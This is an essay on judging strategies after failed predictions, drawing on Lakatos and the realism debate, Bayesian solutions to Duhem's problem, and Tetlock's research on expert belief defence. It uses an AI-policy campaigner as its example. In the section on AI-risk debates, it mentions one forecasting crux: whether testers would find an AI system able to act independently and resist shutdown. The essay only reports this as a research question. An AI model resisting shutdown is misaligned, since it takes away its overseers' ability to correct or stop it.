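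Stephen Walt studied alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979, and found that states balanced against the states that threatened them, which were not always the strongest. The same idea explained why so many countries had sided with the United States against the weaker Soviet Union. Walt called this "balance of threat" and presented it as a refinement of Waltz. Randall Schweller then argued that bandwagoning, or joining the stronger side, is more common than Walt or Waltz supposed, because dissatisfied states do it in the hope of a reward. He called his theory "balance of interests".

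Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder argued that when there are several great powers, a state that thinks attackers have the advantage will tie itself to its allies and follow them into war, as in 1914, while a state that thinks defenders have the advantage will leave the fighting to others, as in the 1930s. They called the first behavior "chain-ganging" and the second "buck-passing".

Meanwhile the historian Paul Schroeder had looked for balancing in Europe between 1648 and 1945 and found little of it. Several states left the first coalition against revolutionary France after 1793. Others sided with France after its victories, for instance when the second coalition collapsed in late 1799. By Schroeder's account, the states that resisted Napoleon did so because he kept attacking them. In the 1930s Britain and France were slow to oppose Hitler, and many smaller countries tried to hide or join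 him.

Vasquez objected that the new concepts together could turn almost any of this into support for realism. Waltz can explain states that oppose the strongest power, Walt those that oppose a weaker but more threatening one, Schweller those that join the strong, and Christensen and Snyder those that wait for another state to act. Popper made the same complaint about Freud and Adler, but here the family of theories is flexible and its individual members are not. Walt and Schweller disagreed with each other, and evidence could show that either was wrong, but the result would count as support for realism in both cases.

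### The five replies

Waltz answered that Vasquez had distorted Lakatos. He argued that facts cannot simply refute a theory, because people need theories to establish the facts, and that what matters most in a theory is how well it explains, not how well it predicts. He also objected to being grouped in one programme with older realists who started from different assumptions. He dismissed Schroeder's evidence as "a melange of irrelevant diplomatic lore" and pointed to the coalitions that eventually formed against Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler.

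Waltz also predicted that China, Japan or both would balance against the United States, which had no equal after the Cold War. Lakatos would have welcomed that prediction, but it follows from Waltz's 1979 theory, not from the later adjustments. It also does not help us choose between Waltz's theory and Walt's. China has since built up its forces, as Waltz would expect, but Walt would expect the same if Chinese leaders feel threatened.

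Elman and Elman (1997) argued in *Lakatos and Neorealism* that Vasquez had misstated Lakatos's criteria and confused Waltz's kind of realism with the claim that balancing is common. Lakatos tells us to expect changes to the belt, and they saw no change to the core. Two years earlier, they had conceded that Schroeder's findings were a problem for Waltz's own theory. But they held that a state under threat can also hide, expand, strike first or join the stronger side without contradicting the wider programme, and that nobody should discard Waltz's theory until there was a better one.

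Vasquez replied that this leaves almost nothing that could count against realism except a state that puts other states' interests before its own. He also thought that waiting for a better theory rewards whichever one is already dominant. On this point Elman and Elman are closer to Lakatos, who said explicitly that there is no falsification before a better theory emerges. The rule matters less for a strategy, because a government can usually abandon one before anyone has invented a replacement.

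Christensen and Snyder defended their theory as a way to predict when states will chain-gang and when they will pass the buck. They agreed that the powers had reacted too weakly to Hitler at first, but argued that some states must have balanced, since Germany was defeated. Vasquez pointed out that the Soviet Union and the United States entered the war in 1941 because Germany and Japan attacked them. If fighting back counts as balancing, the law that states balance predicts only that countries fight when they are attacked.

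Vasquez had an even stronger case with the wars of 1866 and 1870. The political scientist James Morrow had noted that people at that time thought attackers had the advantage, but the threatened states did not chain-gang. This is a fair test because Christensen and Snyder had built their theory on other wars. Christensen answered Morrow by refining the theory so that it also depended on how leaders perceived the balance of power. Whether that was a good adjustment depends on how well the refined theory fits a further set of wars.

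Schweller said that he had refined Waltz's claim and had never denied that balancing is the more common behaviour. His own claim covered dissatisfied great powers that are not under threat, such as Italy and Japan in the Second World War. But Vasquez noted that Prussia, Austria, Russia and Spain had all sided with Napoleon at some point when they had good reason to fear him, so Schweller's theory does not account for them.

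Walt thought that nearly every line of research in the social sciences would fail Lakatos's standard, and he preferred Laudan's standards. He saw realism as a broad approach that can include competing theories without this being a flaw. He also credited his balance-of-threat theory with new facts, including the failure of eastern European states to balance against Germany and the Soviet Union in the 1930s. Vasquez would not count these as new, because each was another case of states failing to balance against power, the problem Walt's theory was meant to solve.

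That seems too strict. Walt formed his theory on the Middle East and then found that it fitted the Cold War alliances, so he did more than relabel the old evidence. If researchers can measure a threat without first looking at who allied against whom, the theory's predictions can fail, and it deserves some credit when they hold. But it does not support Waltz's original claim. Vasquez is right that "refinement" is a generous word for a finding that states generally do not balance against power.

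### What was the core?

The exchange did not settle whether realism was degenerating. Even agreement about every alliance since 1648 would not have settled it, because the participants disagreed about what realism was and which parts formed its core. Vasquez treated balancing as central to realism, so Schroeder's evidence challenged something close to the core. Elman and Elman took the core to be anarchy and self-help, which puts balancing in the protective belt, where realists are free to change it. Waltz was defending one theory, while Walt was defending a whole tradition.

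In *Is Anybody Still a Realist?*, Legro and Moravcsik (1999) accepted much of Vasquez's analysis, but they did not think that balancing was a strong test of realism or that realism was past saving. They accused realists of rescuing the theory by borrowing from its rivals. Liberal theories explain what states do by what domestic groups want, institutionalist theories by international organisations and the information they provide, and what Legro and Moravcsik call epistemic theories by shared beliefs. Realists had traditionally argued against these theories and stressed material power. Now many of them used the same factors to explain what power could not, and kept only the assumptions of anarchy and rationality, which most of their opponents also accept.

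Christensen and Snyder's theory depends on whether leaders *believe* that attackers have the advantage, and in 1914 they wrongly believed it. Vasquez remarks that this leads away from realism and towards psychology. If the theory predicts well, the credit may belong to people who study beliefs rather than to realists. Some realists replied to Legro and Moravcsik that realist theories are as much about what happens to states that ignore power as about why states act as they do. That position is reasonable, but it is another account of realism's core.

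Lakatos gives little help here. He says that a hard core develops slowly, by trial and error, and that sometimes one can say what a programme contained only in hindsight. Prout never set out the programme that Lakatos named after him. This uncertainty matters little to a historian writing about chemistry a century later, but people in the middle of an argument can use it to redefine the core when evidence counts against it. To prevent this, Legro and Moravcsik wrote down realism's core as three assumptions that stress conflict and material power, and held realists to them.

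Some scholars concluded that political scientists had asked too much of Lakatos. In *Liberal International Relations Theory*, Moravcsik (2003) found that liberal theory did well by Lakatos's criteria and realism did badly. He still advised against relying on them, though "very reluctantly", because they favoured his own side. He objected to treating theories as rivals of which only one can survive, and thought it more useful to find out where each applies and how they combine. In *Beyond Lakatos*, Abe (2010) argues that Lakatos is often misread as offering tools for choosing between theories, when he was mostly content to record how well they had done. According to *科學研究綱領方法論在國際關係學門的誤用*, an article in Chinese on the misuse of Lakatos in international relations, Elman and Elman found 100 journal articles from 1971 to 1997 that cited him on international relations or foreign policy. In 84 of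 them, the writers neither discussed nor applied his method.

A strategy's holders are in a better position than the realists because they can state their core claim before anyone tests it, as the campaigner has done with C. If a string of accidents produces no limits, and the campaigner then says the core claim was only ever that "events influence governments", we can compare that sentence with C and see that it is a different and much weaker claim.

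### The second test: did the adjustment predict something new that then happened?

A change made to a strategy after a failure passes this test if it gave the strategy's holders reason to expect something that the earlier version did not, and that thing then happened. The first campaigner's adjustment passes because "no bill was ready" led to a prediction about the neighbouring country. "It was an election year" could also pass if the campaigner went on to predict limits after an accident in a year without an election, and those limits came.

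Adjustments that limit where a claim applies need particular care because they often look like progress. Vasquez imagines a claim that holds in half of all cases. A defender calls the states that fit it "prudent" and the others "impaired", then says the claim is true of prudent states. The narrower claim is worthless unless someone can identify the prudent states without knowing how they behaved. A campaigner who says that accidents lead to limits in "well-governed countries" should therefore list those countries before the next accident.

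The new fact can be a past event, because Lakatos used "prediction" in a wide sense that includes them. Strategists get so few trials that they can hardly do without past events. If one accident made the campaigner think of the missing bill, the campaigner can fairly look for support in records of other accidents in other countries. This is no longer fair if the campaigner already knew those records when making the adjustment, so it is better to let a sceptic choose the cases.

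If an adjustment predicts something new, nobody knows whether it is right until the evidence is in. In the meantime, its holders may keep the core claim, as the astronomers who looked for Vulcan kept Newton's laws. If the prediction fails, they have to give up that adjustment, but not necessarily the core. The failures should stay on the record, though, and after several in a row it becomes hard to describe the strategy as anything but degenerating.

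A successful prediction needs checking as well, because it may be evidence for a different theory. Suppose the campaigner decides that officials act only when voters are angry, predicts limits in the country with the angriest voters, and is right. This is good evidence that angry voters produce laws, but much weaker evidence for C, which says that officials act because they have seen the danger. Someone who thinks that officials never understand AI at all would have expected the same result. Lakatos wanted the successes and failures of rival programmes to be recorded publicly, but he did not say how much a success like this one should count.

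## The Bayesian view: blame can be divided by probability

Lakatos left open how much a single success or failure should count. Bayesians use Bayes's theorem to calculate how much evidence should change the probability a person gives to a claim. The probability before the evidence is the prior, and the probability after it is the posterior. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, two students of Lakatos who became leading Bayesians, thought the theorem resolved the questions he had left open. Deborah Mayo (1996) quotes this claim in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* to dispute it.

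The campaigner could not use logic to work out which of the six statements was false, because logic gives no reason to suspect one more than another. Dietrich and Honenberger (2020), in *Duhem's problem revisited*, call this the logical form of Duhem's problem. In the epistemic form, people have other reasons to suspect some assumptions more than others, and scientists solve such problems every day. The Bayesian view is one of several attempts to explain how they do it.

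### Working out the blame

The calculation is easiest to follow in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.9 means odds of 9. If T is a theory and E is what happened, Bayes's rule reads:

posterior odds of T = prior odds of T × (probability of E if T is true ÷ probability of E if T is false)

The philosopher Jon Dorling added an auxiliary assumption, H, and asked what happens to T and H when the two together predict something other than E. In the campaigner's case, T is the core claim C, H is the statement that A1 to A5 all hold, and E is two years without binding limits. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, makes three assumptions:

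- T and H are independent, so learning that one is true would not change the probability of the other.
- T and H together rule out E.
- If H is false, E has the same probability whether T is true or not. Call this probability *k*.

We also need the probability of E if H is true and T is false, which we can write as *r* × *k*. Here *r* is roughly the share of T's rivals that predict E when H holds, with the more probable rivals counting for more. It is close to 0 if nearly all of them made the same mistaken prediction as T, and 1 if they all predicted E.

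1. If T is true, E can happen only if H is false. The probability of E is then *k* × P(not H).
2. If T is false, E can happen whether or not H is true. The probability of E is then *r* × *k* × P(H) + *k* × P(not H).
3. Divide the first probability by the second. The *k* cancels, and dividing top and bottom by P(not H) leaves 1 ÷ (1 + *r* × odds of H).

So the result for the theory is

posterior odds of T = prior odds of T ÷ (1 + *r* × prior odds of H)

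and the same steps for the auxiliary assumption give

posterior odds of H = prior odds of H × *r* × P(not T).

Because *k* cancels, the formula works equally well however exact the failed prediction was, whether it was "binding limits within two years" or a number of seconds of arc.

### The moon that seemed to speed up

Dorling applied this to an episode from astronomy. The moon appears to be speeding up very slowly, and Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory explained why, which astronomers considered a great triumph. John Couch Adams, one of the two men who had predicted Neptune, later corrected a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, and Newton's theory no longer gave the observed figure. Astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment. They blamed the hidden assumption that the earth turns at a constant speed. If the tides are slowing the earth's rotation, the moon will seem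 to move faster.

This looks like favouritism, since the same observations had counted heavily for the theory and then hardly at all against it. Dorling argues that it was reasonable. He supposes that a typical astronomer of the time gave Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and the hidden assumption 0.6. Most rivals to Newton's theory could not explain the moon's behaviour either, so he puts *r* at 0.02, which he thinks is generous. The prior odds are 9 for T and 1.5 for H, and the posterior odds of T are

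9 ÷ (1 + 0.02 × 1.5) ≈ 8.74.

That is a probability of 0.897, so the theory has lost almost nothing. The hidden assumption falls from 0.6 to 0.003.

H would take most of the blame even if it had started out more probable than T. If we swap the priors, so that T starts at 0.6 and H at 0.9, T falls only to 0.56 while H falls to 0.07. H loses so much probability because, if it were true, hardly any available theory could account for the moon's observed motion.

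### When the rivals saw it coming

Suppose the campaigner gave both the core claim and the full set of auxiliary assumptions a probability of 0.9, and two years pass without limits. The first three rows of this table show what the campaigner should then believe for different values of *r*. The last two rows show how this changes if the campaigner had been less sure of the auxiliaries.

| Prior of T | Prior of H | *r* | Posterior of T | Posterior of H |
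|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.05 |

We can check the third row by counting. Imagine 100 equally likely possibilities. In 81 of them T and H are both true, in 9 only T is, in 9 only H is, and in 1 neither is. The failure rules out the 81. T is true in 9 of the 19 that remain, which is 47%.

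In the first row, by contrast, the campaigner can comfortably keep the core claim. But an *r* of 0.02 would mean that nearly everyone who rejects the core claim had expected limits anyway, for some other reason, which is hard to believe. Someone who rejects the core claim doubts that officials will restrain AI even when they see the danger, and so expects no limits even if A1 to A5 all hold. For this campaigner, *r* is probably close to 1.

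Dorling thinks this is the usual situation in the social sciences, where it is "only too easy" to find a plausible rival that predicted the awkward result. Marx predicted that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism, but they rose, as most other theories would have predicted. Marx also could not have predicted a revolution without being almost certain of his auxiliary assumptions, such as that workers would not gain power within the system. If T starts at 0.9, H starts at 0.99 and *r* is 1, the probability of T falls to 0.08. Dorling's other example is Freud, who inferred from a patient's dream that the patient had witnessed a scene in early childhood. When the parents denied that this had happened, Freud said that they had repressed the memory. Anyone who doubted Freud's theory would have expected honest parents to deny it.

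So the same manoeuvre that was sensible for the astronomers was a poor one for Marx and Freud. Dorling chose easy targets, however, and some events surprise social scientists of every school. Few scholars expected the Soviet Union to collapse when it did, so failing to predict it should not make a theory of international politics much less credible relative to its rivals.

### How sure were you of the auxiliaries?

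The philosopher Michael Strevens published a formula in 2001 that many later writers use. In Dorling's letters, it is

P(T | E) = P(T) × (1 − P(H | T)) ÷ (1 − P(H | T) × P(T)),

where P(T | E) means the probability of T given E. Strevens assumes that the evidence affects the theory only by showing that T and H are not both true. If T and H are independent, P(H | T) is simply P(H), and the formula gives posterior odds of

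prior odds of T × P(not H).

This is Dorling's result with *r* set to 1, because 1 + odds of H equals 1 ÷ P(not H). With both priors at 0.9, Strevens's formula also gives 0.47.

In this version, the result depends heavily on the campaigner's earlier confidence in the auxiliary assumptions. If H had a probability of only 0.5, the probability of the core claim falls from 0.9 to 0.82, which few people would notice. If H had a probability of 0.9, it falls to 0.47. A campaigner who lowered the earlier figure for H from 0.9 to 0.5 after the accident would therefore raise the core claim from 0.47 to 0.82 without any new evidence, so the dated record that the first test requires should include the original probability of H.

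The last row of the table uses the honest campaigner's figure of 0.33. One failure should lower that person's confidence in the core claim from 0.9 to 0.86. Popper could not put a number on that change. If the auxiliaries have an independent 0.33 chance of being true each time, and *r* stays at 1, confidence falls to 0.55 after five failures and to about 0.15 after ten. The failures count for less if one lasting cause explains all ten, but then the campaigner should be able to name that cause and say what will happen once it has gone.

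### Near misses and elastic excuses

A failed prediction can even make a theory more probable. Dorling's formula assumes that if H is false, T explains the result no better than its rivals do, and this assumption is sometimes wrong. The Einstein–de Haas experiment tested the idea that magnetism comes from tiny circulating electric currents. The predicted effect appeared, but its size differed from the prediction by a factor of two. Physicists still took the result as strong support, because without such currents there was hardly any reason to expect the effect. Relativistic quantum mechanics later explained the discrepancy.

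The same could happen to the campaigner. Suppose the two years pass without binding limits, which then arrive in the third. Let C and H each start at 0.5. If C is true and some auxiliary failed, perhaps because the bill took longer to draft, the probability of limits arriving in the third year might be 0.3. If C is false, it might be only 0.05. The probability of the core claim then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, although the prediction was wrong. "It almost happened" can therefore be a fair defence, but only if the near miss would have surprised people who reject the theory.

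Excuses that could fit any outcome do badly by the same arithmetic. Suppose one explanation of the failure gives each of ten possible outcomes, including "no limits", a probability of 0.1. Another explanation, that no bill was ready, gives "no limits" a probability of 0.9. If the two were equally plausible beforehand, the missing bill is nine times as probable as the other explanation after the result. *Evidence and Elimination* (2025) uses this penalty to restate Lakatos's distinction. An adjustment is progressive if it makes the evidence as a whole more probable, through new predictions or through explanations that add little complexity.

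### Gershman on beliefs that survive

Gershman argues that a belief can withstand much contrary evidence even if its holder reasons perfectly. This requires a strong prior belief in the central claim and a tendency to favour auxiliary assumptions that make the contrary evidence highly probable.

Gershman thinks most people have that tendency, because they assume that few causes are at work and that each produces its effect nearly every time. Four-year-olds who saw a cause work only some of the time inferred that something hidden was blocking it, rather than attributing the failures to chance. Someone who thinks this way discards every explanation that doesn't fit the result. The few left fit it almost perfectly, so they seem to an onlooker like excuses invented for the occasion.

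In an experiment that Gershman describes, players chose between two mines in search of gold. Some knew that a bandit would sometimes replace a mine's contents with rocks, and others knew that a tycoon would sometimes replace them with gold, but neither group could tell when this had happened. Players learned more from finding rocks in the tycoon's version, where rocks could only have come from the mine, than in the bandit's version, where the bandit might have put them there. This is sensible, and a campaigner who knows that lobbyists sometimes kill popular bills can likewise infer less from a bill's defeat. The players were somewhat too optimistic overall, however, so good reasoning does not explain everything they did.

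The same reasoning can keep a false belief alive. *When Rituals Fail* applies Gershman's account to rainmaking: if no rain comes, people can keep their faith in the ritual by blaming someone who broke a taboo. For *A belief systems analysis of fraud beliefs following the 2020 US election*, Botvinik-Nezer, Jones and Wager (2023) surveyed 1,642 Americans while officials were still counting the votes, and asked how various results would affect their belief in fraud. People believed in fraud more if their candidate lost and less if he won, and the effect was larger for stronger partisans. *Debunking False Beliefs Requires Tackling Belief Systems* (Olson, 2023) reports that about a third attributed a hypothetical loss almost entirely to fraud. According to Wager, once fraud seems plausible, the announced result stops being evidence about who really won.

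A person like this may be applying Bayes's rule correctly but starting from bad priors, so consistency with the rule is a weak defence of a strategy. Gershman does not claim that people really are this rational, and he accepts that wishful thinking could explain many of the same findings. How many it does explain is a question for psychologists.

Critics reply that Bayesian psychology has the fault it studies. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* argues that when people's behaviour does not match a Bayesian model, its supporters change the priors or say that the brain only approximates the calculation. Gershman answers that if researchers measure someone's prior and likelihoods separately, Bayes's rule allows only one posterior, and the person's actual answer may differ from it. In such studies, people typically use both kinds of information but do not combine them exactly as the rule requires.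 He admits that nobody has yet tested his own account of auxiliary assumptions this thoroughly. His critics want researchers to fix the priors in advance, and we can reasonably ask the same of campaigners.

### Where do the numbers come from?

Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that Strevens's simplifying assumption is much stronger than it looks, because evidence usually does more than show that T and H are not both true. In Dorling's moon example, Strevens's formula would lower the probability of Newton's theory from 0.9 to 0.78, while Dorling's lowers it only to 0.897. They differ because the moon's behaviour also counted against the rival theories, which Strevens's formula leaves out. Strevens replied that they had misread him, and that he meant to isolate only the part of the evidence's effect that comes from refuting the combination. That answers the charge of error,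 but anyone who wants to know how much to believe a theory after a failure needs the whole effect, and should estimate *r* instead of assuming that it is 1.

Mayo (1997) raises a more basic objection in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*. She calls Dorling's method a homework problem in which the student is given a verdict that scientists reached and must find probabilities that would justify it. Swapping the theory and the auxiliary assumption in all the figures would produce the opposite verdict, so the method cannot establish which verdict is right.

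Mayo's example is the physicist Oliver Lodge, who hoped to save Newton's theory after the 1919 eclipse by finding another cause for the displacement of the stars. Lodge was a spiritualist who believed that the ether, which he thought Newtonian physics required, let him communicate with his dead son. He was so confident in Newton's theory that Dorling's method would have made him nearly certain that something other than the sun's gravity had shifted the starlight. Other physicists ignored the strength of his belief and examined each suggested cause separately. One suggestion was that cooled air in the moon's shadow had acted as a lens, but this would have required a large temperature drop that nobody had observed.

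They also accepted an excuse that helped Einstein. One telescope at Sobral in Brazil had given a result close to the Newtonian value, which Eddington and others attributed to the sun's heat distorting its mirror. Newton's defenders had good reason to attack this explanation, but the photographic plates showed a serious change of focus. For Mayo, an auxiliary assumption deserves the blame only if it has failed a severe test of its own, which it would very probably have passed if it were true.

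A Bayesian can reply that the figures are less arbitrary than Mayo suggests. Swapping the priors in the moon example did not reverse the verdict. To reverse it, one must also claim that the rivals to Newton's theory predicted the moon's behaviour, and historians can check whether they did. Lodge's figures can be challenged in a similar way. Einstein's theory had predicted the displacement in advance, so to keep *r* small, Lodge would have had to consider that theory very improbable among the rivals. He could have done so, but he would then have had to defend that judgement to people who disagreed.

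Mayo is right that 0.003 is a startlingly low probability for an assumption that nobody has inspected. It is safer to use the calculation to decide which assumption to inspect first, and then inspect it. Particle physicists work like this. According to *Model Choice and Crucial Tests* (2018), the scientists who found the Higgs boson had tested some of their auxiliary assumptions extensively before anyone built the collider, and could test others with overlapping measurements during the experiment. Bayesians can accept such tests, since the results are further evidence about H. Rowbottom argues that a follower of Popper can use them just as well. The campaigner could ask the committee's clerk whether a bill was ready.

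Theories that nobody has thought of yet are a harder problem, because *r* is supposed to include those rivals too. When Le Verrier proposed Vulcan, hardly any known alternative to Newton's laws explained Mercury's orbit, so a Bayesian of the time would have put *r* close to 0 and blamed the assumption about the number of planets. The formula would have been correct but the estimate badly wrong, because it left out general relativity, which was more than fifty years away. Hartmann, himself a Bayesian, doubts in *The Bayesian Research Programme in the Methodology of Science* (2024) that Dorling's solution would have impressed Lakatos, and says that the standard theory does not deal well with wholly new ideas. He does show that a long and unsuccessful search for alternatives can be evidence for a theory, provided that a search is less likely to find alternatives when fewer exist, and that a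 theory with fewer possible alternatives is more likely to be true. A strategist who has never looked for alternatives cannot use this argument.

### The third test: did a serious rival expect the result?

Applying this test means listing the explanations that informed people held before the event and finding out what each one led them to expect. Dated forecasts are the best evidence, since many people will wrongly remember having expected the event. If people who held a serious rival explanation predicted the failure and the strategy's supporters did not, the supporters should lose a good deal of confidence in the core claim, unless they had already recorded doubts about the auxiliary assumptions. If the failure surprised everyone, it is reasonable to suspect an auxiliary assumption first.

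The rival view must be more than general pessimism. A cynic who expects no accident to change anything will be right about most accidents, but must also explain those in aviation and medicine that did lead to new rules. One better rival to the campaigner's claim is the view that governments respond to a display of AI's power by wanting more of that power.

Successful predictions need the same check. In 2020 Rudy Giuliani and Sidney Powell presented surveillance footage from Georgia as proof that election workers had hidden ballots in suitcases. Cambridge University Press's *Why do so many people believe the 2020 U.S. presidential election was stolen?* (2026) points out that the footage was at least as consistent with workers storing the ballots overnight after finishing for the day. Evidence that two explanations predict equally well cannot favour either of them. The same applies to the campaigner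 who correctly predicted limits in the country with the angriest voters. If C and the theory that politicians simply fear angry voters both gave those limits a probability of 0.8, the odds between the two theories do not change. To distinguish them, the campaigner needs a country where officials have seen the danger but voters are calm.

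## The psychological view: people and institutions protect their beliefs

The three tests so far work best when people honestly report what they expected and accept the result if they were wrong. Psychologists study how far people do this. In their view, a strategy often survives its failures because its supporters defend it regardless of the evidence.

This claim is about those who believe in the strategy, so it cannot settle whether the strategy works. The campaigner may hold on to C out of vanity and still be right about officials. But if people tend to defend their theories in predictable ways, we have reason to check the campaigner's explanation of a failure before accepting it.

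### Nearly wrong and nearly right

In 1998, Philip Tetlock, who later helped run the forecasting tournaments, published two studies of professional observers of world politics in *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses*. Both dealt with close-call counterfactuals, which are claims that history nearly took a different course.

In one study, about explaining the past, experts tended to reject a close call if it undermined the theory they used to explain history. Someone who believes that nuclear weapons keep the peace, for instance, has a motive for denying that the Cuban missile crisis almost ended in war. In the other study, about forecasts, experts tended to accept a close call if it rescued a failed prediction. Someone who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power could say that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 nearly succeeded. Both tendencies were stronger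 among experts who liked simple explanations and settled answers.

Either reaction can be reasonable on its own. A person with good evidence that deterrence works should think the missile crisis was less dangerous than it looked, and a near miss can count in favour of a theory if its critics would not have expected one. Having both reactions is harder to defend, because it means treating an outcome as secure when it fits the theory and as a close call when it doesn't. A campaigner who says a bill "only lost by two votes" should also be ready to say, when a bill passes by two votes, that the prediction nearly failed.

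### Seven defences

Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) draws on forecasts by 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics. It lists seven ways they defended failed forecasts. CXO Advisory, an investment research site, highlights three in its summary: bad timing, close calls and bad luck. The table gives all seven as the campaigner might put them, with the kind of evidence that would make each believable.

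| Defence | The campaigner's version | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions were not met | "Officials never blamed the accident on AI." | Documents from the time showing whom they blamed |
| An outside shock | "The banking crisis took up the whole session." | A bill that was advancing until the crisis began |
| Nearly right | "The bill lost by two votes." | Sceptics who had expected a heavy defeat |
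| Wrong only on timing | "Limits will come next year." | A new deadline, which events then meet |
| Politics is unpredictable | "Nobody could have foreseen this." | Equally modest forecasts before the event |
| The right mistake | "It was safer to expect too much of governments than too little." | Evidence that the opposite error would have cost more |
| Bad luck | "I said 90 per cent, not 100." | About nine successes for each failure, over many forecasts |

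The first defence is the Duhem–Quine problem in everyday language, and it is often correct. If the fifth is right and nobody can predict what legislatures do, the campaigner deserves no credit for the predictions that came true. Someone who uses the sixth admits that the forecast was wrong but defends the decision to act on it. That may be a good defence of the campaigner, but it doesn't support C.

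### How far experts moved

We can't tell from a list of excuses how many were justified, so Tetlock compared experts with a standard they had set themselves. Before the outcome was known, they stated how confident they were in their own view of a situation, and how likely various outcomes were under that view and under a rival one. Tetlock could then use Bayes's rule to calculate how much their confidence should change after the outcome.

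Tetlock divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things by one big idea, and "foxes", who combine many smaller ones. According to a review on Jason Collins's blog, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, foxes surprised by a result changed their beliefs about 59 per cent as much as they should have. Hedgehogs changed theirs 19 per cent as much as they should have, and in some exercises they moved in the wrong direction.

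In the earlier case, the campaigner's confidence in C should fall from 0.9 to 0.47. A campaigner who moved as far as the average fox would stop at about 0.65, and one who moved as far as the average hedgehog would stop at about 0.82.

A rational campaigner who had doubted the auxiliary assumptions from the start could also end up at 0.82. So we can't tell a defensive person from a rational one unless we know, as Tetlock did, what they thought beforehand.

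His result is stronger evidence of stubbornness than most, because nobody can blame the shortfall on priors that the researcher invented. It is still not conclusive, because experts who said afterwards that the conditions were not met were saying that their earlier figures were meant for a different situation, and some of them must have been right. But it is hard to see why hedgehogs would have been right about this so much more often than foxes.

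### Imagining other outcomes

Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow looked for a way to make experts less attached to their theories. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), they asked experts how likely it had been that the Cuban missile crisis would end violently. Some experts considered violence as a single possibility, while others considered specific ways it could have happened, such as a war that stayed in Cuba and one that spread. The experts who considered the specific ways thought violence had been more likely.

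However, after the exercise, the experts' probabilities for peace and for violence tended to add up to more than 1, which makes no sense when exactly one of the two had to happen. Tetlock's book reports that foxes were more prone to this error than hedgehogs, so the people who were best at changing their minds were the easiest to mislead with vivid stories.

The campaigner could try the same exercise before an accident, by imagining in detail how the accident might lead to subsidies for AI companies or to nothing. This would probably make a forecast of 0.9 look too high. But someone who imagines twenty ways for the law to fail will be tempted to give each a few per cent, and should check that the total leaves a sensible probability of success.

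### Eight weeks of argument about AI

Tetlock's experts were reacting to events. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) reports what happens when people with opposite views try to persuade each other. In April and May 2023, one of its studies brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Eleven were specialists in the subject who were worried about this. The other eleven were sceptical, and nine were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments.

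The participants read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and by video for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. From start to finish, the median sceptic's probability for the catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The worried group's estimate was still about 170 times the sceptics', down from 250 times.

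Even this small change had little to do with the debate. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of the six said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from politicians and the public after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 that March.

The researchers also asked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, would find a system that could operate independently and resist being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The two sides expected fairly similar things in the next few years, so events in that period could do little to show which side was right.

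They disagreed about what would come later: how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group thought of the large mammals that died out after humans arrived, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with medians of 30% and 40% for a wider range of disasters that also included a large fall in population or very low well-being.

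This is weak evidence that the 22 people were refusing to budge. Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well. Many of them had presumably met the main arguments before, and hearing a familiar argument again is no reason to change one's mind. Nothing happened during the study that either side had ruled out, so there was no set amount by which they should have changed their views, like the one Tetlock calculated. The organisers had also chosen people because they disagreed strongly. The study does show that intelligent people can understand each other, argue in good faith for weeks and still disagree widely, so a long disagreement about a strategy does not prove that anyone is being evasive.

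Scholars who have done joint research with their opponents report something similar. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% of those asked said the work had changed someone's beliefs, 24% said it had not and 41% gave a more complicated answer. They rarely gave up their original theory, though some had learned where it applied and where their opponent's did, which Lakatos would have seen as work on the protective belt.

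### Inventing an explanation for a stranger

People also invent auxiliary assumptions when they have nothing to protect. In *Humans generate auxiliary hypotheses to resolve conflicts in observational data*, Papakonstantinou, Leong and Lagnado (2024) repeated an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Participants read that a student called Tom W. was clever, orderly and dull and had little sympathy for other people. This description came from psychological tests "of uncertain validity". Participants ranked nine subjects by how likely Tom was to be studying them, then learned that he was training to teach disabled children, and had to explain this.

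Only 8% of participants gave the easiest explanation, that the tests were wrong, even though the instructions had practically suggested it. Three-quarters added something new about Tom, such as a difficult childhood that had made him want to help other children. The 119 participants also explained surprises in two other stories, one about social life and one about the physical world. Across all three stories, 52% of the answers contained an invented auxiliary assumption and 37% blamed the original report. For the physical story alone, 60% blamed the report.

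In a second experiment, 29 participants read pairs of conflicting reports, this time with clear signs of how trustworthy each source was, so they could have dismissed the less trustworthy one. They still invented an auxiliary hypothesis in 27% of cases. When an unreliable report came first and a reliable one contradicted it, 11 of the 29 did so. The group was too small to show whether the reliability of the sources made a difference.

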